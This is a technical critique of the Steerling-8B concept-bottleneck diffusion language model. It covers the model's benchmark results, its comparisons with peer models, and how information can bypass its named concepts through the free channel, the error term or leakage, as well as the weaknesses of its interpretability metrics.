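With an error of 0.11 nats, Steerling's loss is what the formula predicts for a model with less than half its compute. This is because the predicted loss falls slowly between the top slice and Steerling, by about 0.3 nats on average for each tenfold increase in compute and by less towards the end. Some of the shortfall may come from differences in training. The small models trained only on web text and hid tokens at uniformly random rates, while Steerling also trained on code, mathematics and academic papers and spent much of its pretraining with most of the text hidden.

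### Benchmark scores after each stage of training

Steerling's training had three stages. Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens, *mid-training* used another 150 billion with more mathematics and code, and *post-training* taught the model to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where Madsen and colleagues list no score.

| Test | Content | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Post-trained |
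|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 29.8 | 46.4 | 44.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 48.4 | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible endings | 67.3 | 70.3 | – |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 59.6 | 64.2 | – |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | – | 75.9 | – |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 14.0 | 44.4 | 49.2 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | – | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 4.9 | 8.5 | – |
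| MBPP | Writing code | 0.4 | 11.0 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | – | – | 17.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | – | – | 29.5 |

After pretraining, the model scored less than five points above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Its MMLU and WinoGrande scores had peaked around the middle of pretraining and then declined, with the MMLU score falling by about a quarter from its peak. Madsen and colleagues attribute the decline to the masking schedule, which hid more and more of the text as training went on.

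A short experiment supports this explanation. Training continued from the final pretraining checkpoint for 10 billion tokens, using two masking schedules with the same data. MMLU rose to 41.6% with uniform masking but fell to 28.0% with heavy masking. GSM8K was slightly higher with heavy masking, so heavy masking did not damage every skill.

The choice of data affected mathematics scores even more. In similar 10-billion-token runs, a mixture with half its tokens from a mathematics collection raised the GSM8K score to 44.1%, while training only on code lowered it to 8.6%.

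Mid-training also taught the model to respond when someone increases a concept's strength. To check whether this harmed performance, Madsen and colleagues repeated the mathematics-heavy run with the steering phases added. None of the five benchmark scores they compared changed by more than 1.6 points, and two rose. The two full-size models are otherwise matched, but both have the concept module, so the comparison measures only the effect of the steering phases.

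The small declines on MMLU and ARC-Challenge after post-training are hard to interpret. The post-trained model had to generate its answers, whereas developers often score a base model by the probability it assigns to each option.

### How Steerling compares with other models

Madsen and colleagues compare the mid-trained model with six open models of similar size. They took the other models' scores from published reports.

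| Test | Steerling-8B | LLaMA2 7B | DeepSeek 7B | LLaMA3 8B | Gemma 1 7B | LLaDA 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| PIQA | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 73.6 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 45.9 | 79.8 |
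| GSM8K | 44.4 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 48.7 | 46.4 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| MATH | 8.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 19.1 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 67.3 |

Steerling's score is 6.2 points, or 11%, below the average of its six peers (57.8), so the claim that it is "within approximately 10%" of them is about right on average. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek by 2 to 3 points, but scores 17% below the average of the other four and 23% below OLMo 2.

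Steerling leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that test, Steerling averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Most of Steerling's GSM8K score comes from the extra mathematics in mid-training, so the lead is stronger evidence that this data helps than that the architecture does. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, Steerling scores lowest of all seven models.

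The 10% shortfall applies to the base model, and the gap is larger for the post-trained version that people would use in conversation. That version of Steerling averages 33.6 on the six tests used at that stage, 26% below the average of 45.4 for five instruction-tuned peers. It beats LLaMA2 but scores below DeepSeek, which had been behind it in the previous comparison.

Some score differences may come from how the models were tested. OLMo 2 scores 79.8 on ARC-Challenge, while no other base model exceeds 53.2, which suggests that OLMo 2's developers presented the questions in a different format. Averaging published scores can hide several such differences.

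Steerling's peers used more compute, which counts in its favour, but the paper is inconsistent about how much more. It says that every peer used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling, but also that Steerling outperforms models trained on comparable budgets. The February release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), is clearer. It says that Steerling used less compute than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek and performed within range of models that used 2 to 10 times as much. But good performance for the compute does not show that the concept module causes no loss, because better data could offset one.

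LLaDA is the peer most similar in design, since it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling roughly matches it on HellaSwag and beats it on PIQA and ARC-Challenge, but scores 19.5 points lower on MMLU and 25.9 points lower on GSM8K. In Steerling's own experiments, masking and data made the largest differences on those two tests. LLaDA was also trained on different text and with more compute, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module.

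### Generation speed

At 8 billion parameters, the concept module accounts for about 3% of the arithmetic, so it should not slow generation much. The decoding method could slow it more. For the benchmarks, Madsen and colleagues start with a block of 64 hidden tokens, run the model, reveal the one token with the highest confidence, and repeat. Filling a block takes up to 64 runs, as many as an autoregressive model needs for 64 tokens, but each run processes the whole block instead of one new token.

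Processors can handle many positions at once, so this does not make generation 64 times slower. Revealing several tokens per run would speed up generation, possibly with some loss of quality. Either way, diffusion would account for most of the speed difference from an ordinary autoregressive model. A developer would have to time the same diffusion model with and without the concept module to find the module's effect.

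### The missing control

There is no matched 8B model without the concept module, so nobody can separate the module's effect from the effects of data and diffusion. In the masking and data experiments, choices unrelated to concepts changed individual scores by 14 to 35 points, far more than the average shortfall one might attribute to the module.

Guide Labs produced all the Steerling results described here and has a commercial interest in them. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents an interpretable AI platform that runs on the instruction-tuned model. That interest is a reason to want outside tests, particularly of claims that depend on the choice of peer models or the wording of the result. A GreaterWrong forum post about *Steerling-8B* questions whether the labelled concepts cause the model's decisions, but it does not measure performance.

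Guide Labs has released the weights of the base model, so other researchers can rerun the benchmarks under one set of conditions. That would correct the comparison with peer models but would not isolate the module's effect on performance. Measuring that effect requires training a control model without the module, because removing the module from a finished model does not recreate the model that would have developed without it.

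Doing this at full size would be expensive, since Steerling's pretraining alone took 320 A100 processors about three weeks. A smaller test could train one ordinary and one concept model with $10^{21}$ FLOPs each, using less than 3% of Steerling's compute in total. This would extend the matched range by a factor of ten, far enough to see whether the loss gap keeps shrinking.

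## Do the concepts carry the prediction, or does information get round them?

A concept layer can have a loss gap near zero because its concepts hold everything the model needs, or because information they lack reaches the output another way. Information can bypass the named concepts through the free channel, through an error term that the layer passes on, or through leakage, where a concept's activation carries more than its label describes. Blocking one route makes the model more likely to learn to use the others, so researchers have to test each of them.

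### Extra information in a named concept

Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Suppose this unit has an activation of 0.9 in reports on men's matches and 0.8 in reports on women's matches, while a "match report" unit has an activation of 1 in both. Both units agree with their labels. But the output head can compute

$$\ell_{\text{he}} - \ell_{\text{she}} = 20 \times \text{sports} - 17 \times \text{match report},$$

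which is 1 for men's matches and −1 for women's. If these are the only two possible words, the probability of "he" is 0.73 in one case and 0.27 in the other. The prediction depends on gender, but a list of the active concepts would mention only sport.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c}, c),$$

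where $y$ is the label to predict, $c$ the on/off concept values, $\hat{c}$ the continuous ones, and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. If the two kinds of report are equally common and the probabilities above are correct, the on/off values leave an even guess, or 0.693 nats of uncertainty. The continuous values leave 0.582, so the leakage is 0.111 nats.

A researcher can test for leakage by rounding each activation to 0 or 1, refitting the output head to the rounded values, and measuring the rise in loss. Without refitting, rounding in the example changes the logit difference to 3 in every report, and the loss rises by 0.97 nats, nearly nine times the leakage, because the head was fitted to values of 0.8 and 0.9. A refitted head would assign equal probability to both options, and the loss would rise by 0.111 nats, which equals the leakage.

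Even then, leakage may not explain all of the rise. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that continuous values also show how uncertain the model is about a concept, and rounding discards this useful information.

Leakage can arise even when the concept units learn nothing about the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained two units to detect the handwritten digits 4 and 5, then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those units. None of the images contained a 4 or a 5, so the true concept values were always zero. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the units' continuous activations preserved those differences.

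An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the layer had units for the signs of only two. When those signs disagree, the third number decides the label, so a network given the true on/off values reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one.) When the units and the final network were trained jointly, the AUC was 0.999. Each unit had learned to encode part of the missing sign, which could be predicted from either unit with an AUC of about 0.75. Anyone looking only at task performance would have concluded that two concepts were enough.

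Rounding is a weaker test when there are many units. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random on/off concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. After mid-training, Steerling uses up to 32 of its 33,732 named concepts at each token. The choice of which 32 are active can convey up to about 364 bits, so a lot of information could leak through that choice even if the concepts' strengths carried none.

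Steerling's labels leave further room for leakage because they record only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text. The concept loss uses the probability that it occurs at one or more of the chunk's hidden tokens,

$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1-k_t),$$

where $k_t$ is the concept's activation at token $t$. If one activation is 0.99, this probability is at least 0.99 whatever the others are. The other activations can then vary with unrelated information at almost no cost.

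To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concept values with the true labels for part of the training, as in Koh's independent scheme. A model in use has no labels to rely on, so they reduced the share of steps that used true labels from all at the start to half by the end of pretraining and none by the end of mid-training. The protection against leakage therefore weakened during training and then disappeared.

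### Copies in the free channel

CB-LLM shows how information can bypass the concepts through a free channel even when the concepts appear to work. Without the adversarial loss, its named units still identified the topic of a text, but increasing their activations had much less effect on what the model wrote. The free channel was probably supplying much of the topic information.

An unlabelled unit does not reliably capture just the information that the named concepts omit. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to their two-concept model, it did not consistently learn the missing sign and sometimes encoded the signs that already had their own units. The named units still carried information about each other's concepts.

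Penalising correlation between units did not solve this either. In a further test on handwritten digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three concepts from any part of the concept layer, although its parts were uncorrelated. Uncorrelated values can still contain information about each other. If a named value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a free value is its square, their covariance is zero, but the free value shows whether the named value is zero.

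A stronger test is to train a classifier on the free channel of the finished model and measure how well it predicts each named concept. This classifier should be able to find nonlinear copies of the concepts, which CB-LLM's linear adversary could miss. If it succeeds, the free channel contains the concept information, but the output head may not use it. To check whether it does, the researcher has to remove that information from the free channel and measure the change in loss.

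### The error term and edits to concepts

Steerling splits the hidden state $h$ into a named part $\hat{k}$, a free part $\hat{u}$ and an error term $\varepsilon$:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

The output head receives $\bar{h}$, which always equals $h$, so the model's performance in normal use is no evidence that the named concepts are meaningful.

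Madsen and colleagues also require an explanation to predict what happens when someone edits a concept. If $K_c$ is the direction of concept $c$ and $k_c$ its activation, switching it off while keeping the other parts fixed changes the logit of token $y$ by exactly

$$-k_c\,K_c^{\top}W_y.$$

This lets a user calculate the effect of an edit before making it. But the calculated and actual effects agree because of the algebra, and would agree just as exactly for random directions. The error term also has to stay fixed, because recalculating it would restore the original hidden state and cancel the edit.

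In practice, steering adds a concept's direction to the hidden states at several layers, so the exact formula does not cover its effect on the text. Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts, using a language model to rate how strongly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. In a late pretraining checkpoint, steering raised the average rating from 0.03 to 1.07, but about a third of the concepts' own units stayed close to zero at every steering strength. After mid-training, which included training with steering, the average was 1.25. These results show that the directions can influence the text, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses the same units without steering.

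Removing a part and measuring the loss is more informative about ordinary predictions. The 1.5B model trained without the error term performed clearly worse, so the named concepts and free channel together could not replace it at that size. To measure how much the named concepts contribute on their own, researchers would need to remove or replace the named and free parts separately. Replacing a part with its average value, or its value from another passage, would be a fairer test than setting it to zero, which can push the hidden state far outside its normal range.

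### What a concept contribution of 0.876 means

Madsen and colleagues summarise the role of the concept module with a metric they call *concept contribution*. If the named part adds $\ell_k$ to a token's logit, the free part adds $\ell_u$ and the error term adds $\ell_\varepsilon$, the metric is

$$1 - \frac{|\ell_\varepsilon|}{|\ell_k| + |\ell_u| + |\ell_\varepsilon|}.$$

The mid-trained Steerling-8B has an average score of 0.876 over predictions on text not used for training, so the error term accounts on average for 12.4% of the absolute contributions to a logit.

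The other 87.6% combines the named concepts and the free channel, so the score doesn't separate their contributions. If the error term contributes 1.24 to a logit, the score is 0.876 whether the named concepts contribute 1 and the free channel 7.76, or the named concepts 7.76 and the free channel 1. A free channel that rebuilt the entire hidden state by itself would score the maximum of 1, with no contribution from any named concept.

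The results for Steerling give only the combined score. Madsen and colleagues varied the free channel's width and tested a compressed version, but they kept the channel in both experiments, so neither shows how well the named concepts would do without it. The compression test does show how strongly the free channel affects the score. Replacing its full set of directions with the compressed version lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the measured quality of the named concepts' directions did not change. The hidden states had 2,304 coordinates, but the compressed directions could span at most 256 dimensions, which left more of the hidden states to the error term.

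The score can also be misleading when contributions cancel, because it uses absolute values. If the named part adds 10 to a logit, the free part subtracts 10 and the error term adds 2, the score is $20/22 \approx 0.91$, although the final logit of 2 equals the error term's contribution. The score can be misleading even without cancellation, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. For example, the named part might add 5 to the logits of both "yes" and "no", while the error term adds 1 to "yes" and subtracts 1 from "no". The score is then 0.83 for each word, but the error term alone determines which is more likely.

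A more useful report would give the named, free and error contributions separately, with their signs, for the difference between the chosen token and its closest competitor. Steerling's formula already provides these numbers, and outside researchers could calculate them from the released weights.

### The other three metrics and their trends

*Concept loss* measures how well the named units predict the labels on new text. *Concept independence loss* measures the covariance between the named and free parts. For *known concept alignment*, a language model is shown the tokens that a concept's direction promotes most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the concept's name.

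Madsen and colleagues fitted two trends to the small diffusion models with concepts and used these trends to predict Steerling's scores. One trend used only training compute, and the other used model size and the number of training tokens.

| Metric | Better | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and tokens | Mid-trained 8B | Post-trained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
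| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four metrics improved with compute in both the autoregressive and diffusion families. Increasing model size mainly reduced the concept and independence losses, while more training text mainly improved alignment.

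Whether the error term's share would keep shrinking depends on the fit. In the compute-only fit, concept contribution rises to 1, but that fit explains only half of the variation between models. The fit using model size and tokens explains 88% of the variation, and in it concept contribution levels off at about 0.86, with a 90% interval of 0.85 to 0.88. Steerling's 0.876 falls within that interval. The error term's share may therefore stay at roughly one eighth in larger models, although changes to the training recipe could alter this.

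A concept loss of 0.002 is low partly because the average includes tens of thousands of concepts that are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk had 10 of the 33,732 labels, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 10 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0027 without reading the text. To judge how well the named units detect their concepts, we would need their accuracy on the concepts that are present and their rate of false alarms.

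The independence loss has no natural scale either. Halving every free-channel vector would cut the loss to a quarter without changing the information the vectors hold. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output head is linear, so uncorrelated parts make uncorrelated contributions to each logit. The measure is useful for dividing up a logit, but it does not rule out nonlinear copies of a concept in the free channel. The loss almost doubled in post-training while concept contribution rose, so a larger contribution from the module can come with more overlap between its parts.

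Known concept alignment is the only one of the four measures that directly compares a concept's direction with its name. A score of 3.77 suggests that many directions favour related words. The score does not measure whether the unit is active at the right time or contributes much to the prediction. Pretraining did not directly optimise alignment, so the pretrained score of 3.73 is better evidence than it would be if pretraining had. The steering phases in mid-training did push concepts towards characteristic words, so later improvements may partly reflect that training.

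### How much random units can achieve

The free channel learns mainly by reconstructing what the named concepts leave out, much as an SAE reconstructs a whole hidden state. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether good reconstruction shows that an SAE has found meaningful features.

One experiment tested four SAE designs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. Even a successful design can therefore miss many rare features while reconstructing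 the vectors fairly well.

Experiments on Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown, compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions. One fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder at random values. The third, called *soft-frozen*, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or above. The table gives approximate results for BatchTopK SAEs, except for variance explained, which is for JumpReLU SAEs. Probing measures how well a single unit detects a concept, and the editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute can be changed without changing others.

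| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing, 225 active units | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version comes closest to the trained SAEs overall, but calling it random is misleading because a direction that starts at right angles to a useful feature can move until its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6, and the encoder can learn freely. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. They did best in probing, where an SAE with random decoder directions matched a trained one. With 73,728 units to choose from, some will separate any given pair of categories quite well by chance.

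The paper uses these results to criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs, and does not conclude that SAEs find nothing meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a related conclusion from 113 probing datasets, where improved baselines could match SAE units. For a concept-bottleneck model, good reconstruction or a few convincing unlabelled units are therefore weak evidence that the free channel consists of concepts. Guide Labs could run a similar control by fixing the free channel's directions at random values and measuring how far concept contribution falls. Named concepts have the advantage that researchers can compare them with labels chosen in advance.

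### Coverage by named concepts and performance

When a task needs only a few concepts, a developer can remove the free channel and the error term and round every concept value. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026) built an email classifier with six on/off concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". They trained the concept detectors and the final classifier separately and used no free channel. The system correctly classified 92.3% of test emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Six on/off values have 64 combinations, so a person could inspect the classifier's output for each one.

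Naming everything a language model needs is harder. In their survey of intrinsically interpretable models, Gao and colleagues describe side channels as trading "partial structural fidelity" for better performance. Without a side channel, the model loses any information the named concepts omit, unless training packs it into the named units. Adding one can recover performance, but the named concepts then explain less of each prediction. Researchers could measure this trade-off by training models with side channels of different sizes, including none, and reporting each model's loss alongside the named concepts' share of its predictions. No such measurements exist for Steerling, so it is unclear how much performance its users would give up for predictions based mainly on named concepts.

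Madsen and colleagues defend this design by arguing that a model should report the part of a prediction that its concepts do not explain. They do not claim that the whole model is understandable. The case for an explicit remainder is strong when the alternative is hidden leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues' two-concept model had no free channel or error term, so an explanation would have attributed every prediction entirely to the two named concepts, even though they also carried information about a third.

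Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model chose the word "guilty". The word's logit is 10, of which 2 comes from named concepts, 7 from the free channel and 1 from the error term. The auditor can see that 80% of the logit has no description chosen in advance, and can investigate the free units. Concept contribution would score this prediction 0.9, because it counts the free channel as well as the named concepts. That score is hard to reconcile with Madsen and colleagues' own definition of a concept, which requires a human-readable description as well as a variable in the model. The free units have no such description when training ends, so counting them as explained overstates how much of the prediction a person can understand.

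Even when the remainder is reported, the contribution of 2 from named concepts could contain leakage. The error share could also be much larger on the predictions an auditor cares about than its average across ordinary text. A developer who wants to rely on the explanations should therefore publish the separate shares for those predictions and test the named units for leakage on the same text.
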